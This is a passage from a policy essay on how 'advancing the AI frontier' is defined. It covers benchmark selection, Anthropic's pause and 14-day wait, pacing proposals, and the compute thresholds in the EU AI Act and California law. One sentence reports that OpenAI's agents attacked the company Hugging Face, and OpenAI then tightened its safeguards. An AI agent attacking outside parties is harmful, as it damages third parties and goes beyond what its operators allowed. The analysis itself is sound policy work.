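Companies also have to decide whether unreleased systems count. Google's announcement of Gemini 3 included results for Deep Think, a mode in which the model reasons for longer and which only safety testers could use at first. Deep Think scored 41.0% on Humanity's Last Exam, against 37.5% for the ordinary Gemini 3 Pro. As with Mythos Preview, the top score depended on whether the comparison included systems that customers couldn't yet use.

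The boundary between a model and a product is equally unclear. Neon can assign work to several copies of Hydrogen, so a score for such a system belongs to more than one model. ARC Prize also tested Astra in a setup where the model could write and run its own programs. Astra built maze solvers and other tools for individual games, and ARC Prize treats those results as the combined performance of the model and its tools. Excluding tools makes models easier to compare, but the systems that people use, or have reason to fear, usually include them.

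### Deliberate selection and honest disagreement

A misleading list doesn't prove that anyone meant to mislead. Roque and colleagues use "cherry-picking" for accidental selections as well as deliberate ones, because both can distort a ranking. *The UCR Time Series Archive* adds that outsiders can hardly ever tell whether researchers chose their datasets before or after seeing the results.

Reporting tests that a model lost is a sign that its maker didn't choose the categories only to flatter it. Google kept SWE-bench Verified in the Gemini 3 table even though the model trailed on it, and Anthropic volunteered that Opus 5 was behind on cybersecurity. It would look worse if a company used a test in every launch for two years, then dropped it without explanation when a rival took the lead. A useful check is to judge each new model by the categories its maker used last time.

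The dispute over ARC-AGI-3 looks more like honest disagreement. OpenAI argues that a benchmark always measures a model together with the technology around it. ARC Prize wanted a minimal setup that was the same for everyone. Both positions are reasonable, and each also suited the interests of the side that held it, since OpenAI wants a high score and ARC Prize wants its test to stay meaningful.

A company that has to publish all its results can no longer hide the unfavourable ones. But two people who disagree about whether computer use is a capability or a product feature can look at the same complete results and still give opposite verdicts on N.

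### Possible remedies

Fixing the list in advance is the most direct protection against deliberate selection. The list would have to specify the harness and the comparison set as well as the categories, or a company could adjust them after seeing the results. Singh and colleagues similarly propose that Chatbot Arena publish every score, including those of private versions, and limit how many versions a developer can test at once, perhaps to three.

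LMArena's September 2025 policy is milder. The site lists only publicly available models and marks a score as preliminary until the model has collected enough fresh votes after release. Developers can still test several versions privately. The fresh votes should remove most of the advantage from luck, but not the advantage of choosing a version that suits the site's voters.

A longer list of tests also helps. Roque and colleagues found that the risk of naming the wrong method as the best fell by about 40% when the number of datasets rose from three to six. But a company can often predict its strengths before training a model. Anthropic can guess, without seeing a new model's results, that a list with many coding tests will suit it.

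Letting outsiders choose the categories removes the most obvious conflict of interest, but companies can still pick which outsider to quote. Google's announcement of Neon cites first place on one Artificial Analysis index, third on another, and second on both the Vals Index and a ranking from Arena. Google included the less flattering results, but a company could easily mention only the first place.

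Outside testers may also depend on the companies they rank. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) examines the risks of evaluators that keep part of their process hidden, and warns that models can overfit to the formats and subjects popular on Chatbot Arena. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of the site's data, while 83 open-weight models together received about 30%. A tester that gives developers this much material to train on partly shapes the results it measures.

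The components in Epoch AI's analysis would make strange dimensions for a frontier rule, even though they are based on statistical patterns in models' scores rather than on people's labels for the tests. A model could take the lead on the "Claudiness" component by getting worse at vision and very hard maths. Two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 2024 are among the component's top five models, and the much more capable GPT-5 is among its bottom five. The direction is also arbitrary, because reversing every sign would describe the data equally well and would move GPT-5 into the top five.

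Data are more useful for finding near-duplicates. If two maths tests rank models almost identically, an index can treat them as one test, which would prevent the kind of double counting that removed N's lead. But similar rankings don't prove that two skills are the same. Hacking scores might closely follow coding scores for years, until a company trains a hacking specialist like the invented model H. A tester who had merged the two categories would then see only part of H's lead.

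Testers can also report results at several levels of detail, as ARC Prize now does by labelling results from its two harnesses separately on its leaderboard. Such a report would show that N has a clear 10-point lead at computer use, but that its lead in the average score disappears if maths counts twice.

This seems the best option for people who want to compare models, since it shows which leads depend on the category boundaries. It is less useful to a company that has promised to do something whenever it advances the frontier. The company has to either act or not, so its policy must specify which list of categories to use.

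## Company promises, pacing rules and laws that depend on the definition

In March 2024, Anthropic launched its Claude 3 models, and critics accused it of breaking a promise not to advance the frontier. The company's defenders replied that Claude 3 hadn't advanced the frontier and that Anthropic had never promised not to advance it.

### The Claude 3 dispute

The alleged promise came to public attention through Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and early investor in Anthropic, who reportedly understood the company to have committed not to "meaningfully advance the frontier with a launch". In its launch announcement for Claude 3, Anthropic said that Opus, the largest model, "outperforms its peers on most of the common evaluation benchmarks for AI systems". It also described Opus as leading the frontier of general intelligence.

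Anthropic itself published those claims about Opus. In a 2023 essay on its approach to safety, it had also written that it generally didn't publish its capabilities research because it didn't want to "advance the rate of AI capabilities progress". The essay explains a publication policy and makes no promise about products. The evidence for the promise is second-hand, from people describing what they say they learned in private conversations. Anthropic's reply that it had no such policy is also known only second-hand.

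The argument that Claude 3 hadn't advanced the frontier relied on a newer version of OpenAI's GPT-4. Anthropic's main table compared Opus with GPT-4 as OpenAI had launched it a year earlier. A note under the table acknowledged that engineers had reported higher scores for a newer version with prompts optimised for the tests. Microsoft researchers had published such results for seven of the benchmarks:

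| Benchmark | Claude 3 Opus | GPT-4 at launch | Newer GPT-4, optimised prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 86.8 | 86.4 | 90.1 |
| GSM8K (school arithmetic) | 95.0 | 92.0 | 95.3 |
| MATH (competition problems) | 60.1 | 52.9 | 68.4 |
| HumanEval (short programs) | 84.9 | 67.0 | 87.8 |
| BIG-Bench Hard (mixed reasoning) | 86.8 | 83.1 | 89.0 |
| DROP (reading with arithmetic) | 83.1 | 80.9 | 83.7 |
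| HellaSwag (everyday situations) | 95.4 | 95.3 | 95.3 |
| Average | 84.6 | 79.7 | 87.1 |

Opus passes all four rules on these tests if GPT-4 at launch is the only rival. If the newer version of GPT-4 is also included, Opus fails the dominance and weighted-index rules, and passes the any-dimension and non-dominated rules only because it leads by 0.1 points on HellaSwag. That test has about 10,000 questions, so the standard error of a single score is about 0.2 points. "Meaningfully" presumably means by some margin, and with almost any margin Opus fails all four rules.

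But these seven tests don't include GPQA, a test of graduate-level science on which Anthropic had one of its best results. Opus scored 50.4 and the original GPT-4 scored 35.7, and Microsoft's list had no GPQA score for the newer GPT-4. If Opus was also well ahead of that version, it did advance the frontier under the any-dimension rule.

Part of the dispute was about the definition. People could disagree about whether the newer GPT-4 belonged in the comparison, whether scores with special prompts counted, and how large a lead on a single test had to be to count as an advance. Whether Anthropic had made a promise is a separate question. If it hadn't, it broke no promise, even if Opus was far ahead on every test. If it had told investors that it would hold back, both the scores and its exact words matter.

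Some observers thought nobody should have believed such a promise, because a company with hundreds of staff and billions of dollars of investment was very unlikely to keep its best product off the market for long. Others answered that Anthropic was founded before ChatGPT, when a race between companies looked less inevitable. Both points concern whether it was reasonable to rely on the promise, which is a separate question.

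A written promise would have prevented much of the confusion. For example, Anthropic could have promised not to launch any model that scored more than 2 points above the best available model on any of ten named tests. Critics might have thought this too weak, but they could have checked whether Anthropic kept its promise.

### A pause that requires a lead

Earlier versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to pause if its safeguards weren't adequate for the models it was developing. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that commitment. Semafor reported at the time that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

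The argument for the change is that a pause by one careful company may achieve little if a less careful one is just as advanced and continues. But the change makes the policy depend on what counts as a lead. Suppose the company that makes N finds its safeguards inadequate. N leads Q by at least 10 points on two dimensions, but by only 1.25 points on the equally weighted index, and it has no lead under the dominance rule. With a margin of 5 points, the company would have to pause if a lead on one dimension were enough, but not if the policy used the index or the dominance rule.

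The result is worse for H, the hypothetical model that specializes in hacking and ranked third on the index. A company that measured its lead by the index could justify continuing to develop H without adequate safeguards by saying it was behind, even though no competitor had anything nearly as dangerous.

People in the industry often measure leads in months instead of points. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports Amodei's view that only a few months usually separate the leading American laboratories, and that these laboratories are sometimes 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Points can be converted into months if the pace of progress is steady. At Epoch AI's estimate of 14 points a year on its general index, Claude Fable 5's 0.77-point lead over GPT-5.5 Pro comes to about 20 days.

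Measuring a lead in months still requires a rule for which capabilities count. The makers of P might need one month to match N at coding and six months to match it at computer use, so N's lead would be one month or six depending on which counted. It is also hard to know how long a lead is until a rival has caught up, especially if the rival has better models that it hasn't released.

If a company has to pause only while it has a significant lead, the pause also tends to end as competitors catch up. Suppose a company is 5 points ahead on an index, its competitors gain 14 points a year, and a significant lead means at least 3 points. If the company stops making progress, its lead drops below 3 points after about 52 days. It may then start again, however dangerous its model is and whether or not its safeguards are ready.

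### The 14-day wait

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced a 14-day waiting period that applies after Anthropic trains a model that "advances the frontier of capabilities", as quoted by Häggström. Anthropic doesn't have to be far ahead for it to apply. During the waiting period, the company won't use the model for research aimed at making future models more capable, though it may use it for safety and alignment work. Amodei presents this as an experiment and a much weaker version of what he wants the law to require.

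The law Amodei proposes would impose a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could extend substantially. Its trigger is worded differently and covers a frontier model with "significantly greater capabilities". Amodei doesn't define the trigger in either passage. He doesn't say whether one capability is enough or what the new model's capabilities should be compared with.

Three of the invented models show how much this leaves open. N's rivals are P and Q. The other two have only coding and maths scores, and their rivals score (90, 40) and (40, 90).

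| New model | Any-dimension rule | Dominance rule | Non-dominated rule | Index with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N | 14-day wait | no wait | 14-day wait | 14-day wait |
| (70, 70) | no wait | no wait | 14-day wait | 14-day wait |
| (55, 55) | no wait | no wait | 14-day wait | no wait |

Under the dominance rule, the wait would not apply to N even if it scored 100 on coding, maths and computer use, because N is worse than both rivals at vision.

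The word "significantly" in the proposed law suggests a margin. With a margin of 5 points on the index, N would no longer have to wait, because it leads by only 1.25. The model with (70, 70) would have to wait, because it leads by exactly 5. Under the any-dimension rule with the same margin, N would still have to wait, because it leads by 10 points at computer use.

Which models a new one is compared with may matter even more. If Anthropic compares it only with its own earlier models, nearly every flagship will count as an advance. If Anthropic also includes other companies' models, a flagship that one rival model beats at everything won't count under any of the four rules, even if it is much better than what Anthropic's researchers used before.

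Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that Anthropic also decides what counts as off-limits capabilities research and what counts as exempt safety work, and that Amodei mentions no log of which jobs use a new model. If researchers used a new model to find bugs in training software, their work might make the next model safer as well as more capable, so the company could reasonably call it either safety or capabilities research. Amodei does suggest that an outside evaluator could judge such cases, but an evaluator would also need to know which models the rule covers.

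The end of training is also not clearly defined, because developers often keep training a model after they first have a usable version. If the 14 days start when the base model is complete, they could end before post-training does, and the wait would barely delay the company. If they start only when all training is complete, researchers might use an unfinished version in the meantime.

### How much delay the wait buys

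Several people have estimated how far waiting periods would slow AI development, and they had to assume an answer to the question that Amodei left open. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, used a model of AI progress from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. He assumed that the longer wait began in January 2027 and applied to every incremental improvement. His median estimates were:

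| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | about 2 months | about 3.5 to 5 months |

Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same group's model to estimate the delay to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. They estimated that a 14-day wait would delay it by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126 days. The two sets of estimates are similar but not independent, since any error in the shared model would affect both. Lifland describes his estimates as highly uncertain.

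Gould and Bostock explain that the delays are short because researchers carry on with the best model they already have, which is only slightly worse. Suppose the old model lets a company do research twice as fast as it could without AI, and the new one makes it 2.2 times as fast. During a 14-day wait for the new model, the company does the equivalent of 28 days of unaided research instead of 30.8. Once it has the new model, it could make up the difference in about 1.3 days. If the new model had made research 4 times as fast instead, catching up would have taken 7 days.

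Small improvements compound, however, and ten successive improvements of 10% multiply a company's research speed by about 2.6. A rule that covered only models significantly better than the previous one could exempt all ten. The estimates above would then be too high, because they assume that every improvement has to wait.

The delay Häggström calculates also depends on the definition. He supposes that Anthropic could no longer stop its AI after six more generations of Claude, and that all progress halts during each 14-day wait. The total delay is then 84 days. It would be 42 days if only three of the six generations counted as advancing the frontier, and zero under the dominance rule if a rival was better at something each time.

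Amodei (2026) called for companies to slow the rate at which they improve their models, so that work on preventing risks could keep up. Gould and Bostock quote his suggestion in that essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, the first of two, that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. By their figures, a 60-day wait would add about a third of a year under the broadest definition of what triggers it, which is much less than Amodei had hoped for. A stricter definition could only reduce this.

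Anthropic's other announced delay didn't depend on any definition of the frontier. The company moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January, at least six weeks later. Because other research continues in the meantime, Lifland's model implies that this delays dangerous capabilities by only 2 or 3 days, which he thinks is a slight underestimate. A fixed date is easier to interpret than "advances the frontier", but as Tech Trenches notes, nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule.

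### Pacing by a fixed level

"Pacing" is poorly defined, as is "advancing the frontier". In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) complains that no one knows what pacing means or how it would work, so opponents attack proposals that nobody has made and supporters promise benefits that might never arrive.

*How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defines pacing as controlling when developers create AI systems above a specified capability level. This definition doesn't depend on who is ahead, so a company can check whether its model has reached the level without knowing how capable its competitors' models are, including unreleased ones.

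*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024) found that every company safety policy it examined used capability thresholds, for example for help with biological weapons or for automated AI research. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, the company tightened its safeguards in August 2026 because Astra might reach such a threshold and because OpenAI's agents had attacked the company Hugging Face.

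Amodei also favours fixed levels in another part of his legislative proposal. A government agency would set capability thresholds and could block a company from training or deploying a model that crossed them without matching improvements in safety and security. Diario TI notes that he suggests no values for these thresholds. The law would apply only to frontier companies, so someone would still have to decide which companies qualify. Anthropic (2026) had proposed a more concrete test that June in its *Advanced AI Framework*, which covers models capable enough to pose catastrophic risks and uses revenue and spending thresholds to bring in very large developers.

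A draft bill that Anthropic had been promoting in Congress set a much higher threshold. According to Tech Trenches, which cites Politico, the US Department of Commerce could have asked a judge to halt a model only if there was an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of more than 50 people being killed or seriously injured. This is also a fixed threshold, but for harm instead of capability, and harm is much harder to measure before it happens.

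OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on the same day as Amodei's second essay, proposes a series of capability thresholds that companies would pass only after showing they have sufficient safeguards. OpenAI suggests basing the thresholds partly on perplexity. At the first threshold, it would focus on whether people can still monitor what a model is doing. It gives no numbers and accepts that applying the standards will take some judgement.

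OpenAI's other principle is a limit on how smart AI becomes "relative to people". This again requires a comparison set, in this case humans. Under the any-dimension rule, go programs passed such a limit long ago. Under the dominance rule, a system could be superhuman at science, hacking and persuasion and still be within the limit if people were better at folding laundry. An index would need weights for all of these abilities. Humans' strengths and weaknesses also differ greatly from those of current AI models, so the choice of rule would matter more here than in most comparisons between two models.

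A fixed level avoids arguments about which models to compare against, but it still needs a rule for combining capabilities. Suppose the level is 70 out of 100. N scores 82 at coding but below 70 at maths, computer use and vision, and its average is 68.75. It crosses the threshold if one capability is enough, but not if the threshold applies to every capability or to the average. The model with (70, 70) crosses it under all three rules, although it doesn't lead its rivals on either skill.

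### Limiting effort instead of capability

Another approach is to limit the resources that companies put into making AI more capable, which wouldn't require regulators to know how good any company's models were. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that each company record what it uses its chips for and publish a summary. In their example, capabilities research takes 66% of a company's computing power without pacing and 20% with it. The company could use the rest to serve customers or to work on safety.

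This still requires someone to decide what counts as capabilities research. Dean and Larsen devote a supplement to that question. They acknowledge that their basic method isn't robust enough to verify a slowdown if companies have strong reasons to cheat, but estimate that extra auditing could limit the error to about 6%.

Lifland prefers limits on effort to the capability thresholds that Amodei favors. A limit on effort slows a company even when its models are harmless, and a dangerous model may still arrive early if researchers find a much more efficient method. A threshold stops only the models that reach it, but testers have to notice when one does.

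### What "match or exceed" means in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act gives providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" extra duties, such as testing for serious risks and reporting serious incidents. A model belongs in this group if it has "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines as capabilities that "match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced general-purpose AI models".

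The Frontier Model Forum used similar words when its member companies founded it in July 2023. It defined frontier models as large-scale machine-learning models that "exceed the capabilities currently present in the most advanced existing models" and can perform a wide variety of tasks. The requirement to perform a wide variety of tasks excludes the go program. Unlike the EU's wording, the Forum's definition also excludes models that only match the most advanced existing ones.

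Comparing N with an exact copy of P shows the effect. Another company could make such a copy if P's trained parameters were public. The existing rivals are again P and Q. For the EU's wording, each rule below allows ties.

| Rule | N, EU wording | N, Forum wording | Copy of P, EU wording | Copy of P, Forum wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any-dimension | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Dominance | No | No | No | No |
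| Non-dominated | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Index with equal weights | Yes | Yes | No | No |

The copy never qualifies under the Forum's wording, because it does not exceed P at anything. It qualifies under the EU's wording if matching the best coding score is enough. Including it seems right for a safety law, since the copy can do as much harm as the original. The index reading is less satisfactory, because it excludes the copy for having a lower average than Q, even though no existing model is better at coding.

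Lawmakers almost certainly did not intend the dominance reading. Before N appeared, P and Q were the two best models in the world, but each was worse than the other on at least one dimension. Under this reading, neither had high-impact capabilities, so the law would have placed no extra duties on either.

Whether a new model matches "the most advanced" models also depends on which models count as the most advanced. If P and Q both count, and matching either is enough, the copy of P qualifies under any rule. If only the model with the highest average counts, the copy has to match Q, and it falls short of Q at maths and vision.

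Under both definitions, a model can also lose its frontier status when a newer model surpasses it. P had the highest scores on coding and computer use until N beat it on both, so under the any-dimension rule P no longer matches the best models in anything. If regulators read the EU's definition literally and kept updating the comparison, P's maker would lose its extra duties even though P had not changed and was as useful to a hacker as before. Comparing each model only with those available on its release day would prevent this, but a model's legal status would then depend on who happened to release first.

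### Counting computation instead

This argument is unnecessary in most cases, because the AI Act also presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). California's SB 53 defines a frontier model as one whose training used more than 10²⁶ operations, including any later fine-tuning. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, uses the same figure.

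Developers can estimate the number before training starts. For a typical language model, it is roughly

6 × number of parameters × number of training tokens.

Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens. Training took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, almost four times the European threshold but less than half of the American one. Applying these thresholds doesn't require anyone to choose benchmarks, weight them or select other models for comparison, and a weak vision score or a rival's secret model doesn't change the result.

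A provider can also find out early whether the rules will apply. The AI Act requires it to notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold, which may be long before anyone can test what the model can do.

The drawback of this certainty is that computation is an input to a model and doesn't measure what the model can do. By late 2026, Llama 3.1 405B was far behind the leading models, yet the European presumption still applied to it. A much more capable model could fall below the threshold if its developer had better data or methods.

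Progress in training methods makes such cases more common over time. Suppose better methods cut the computation needed for a given capability by two-thirds each year, and a model that is dangerously good at hacking takes 2 × 10²⁶ operations today. After one year, developers could build an equally dangerous model with about 6.7 × 10²⁵ operations, below the Californian threshold. After three years, they would need about 7.4 × 10²⁴, below the European one too. A fixed threshold therefore misses more dangerous models over time. It also gradually covers more models that are no longer near the frontier, because ordinary models tend to use more computation each year.

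Training totals also leave out computation done after training. A model that reasons for an hour before answering may do far better than the same model answering at once, but the extra computation doesn't count towards the threshold.

Whether these laws cover a hacking specialist like H depends partly on how its developer made it. If the developer fine-tuned a large general model, California's law counts the operations used to train the original model, so H could exceed the threshold despite its low average. But that law covers only models designed for general use, and the developer might argue that H isn't one. A small specialist trained from scratch could stay below every threshold.

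Lawmakers have left ways to correct the thresholds. The European Commission can change its threshold, and California's Department of Technology must review the state's definitions every year and recommend updates. The Commission can also designate a model below 10²⁵ operations if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of models above that threshold, and a provider whose model is above it can argue that the model doesn't have high-impact capabilities. To decide either case, the Commission has to apply the phrase "match or exceed" and choose which capabilities to compare.
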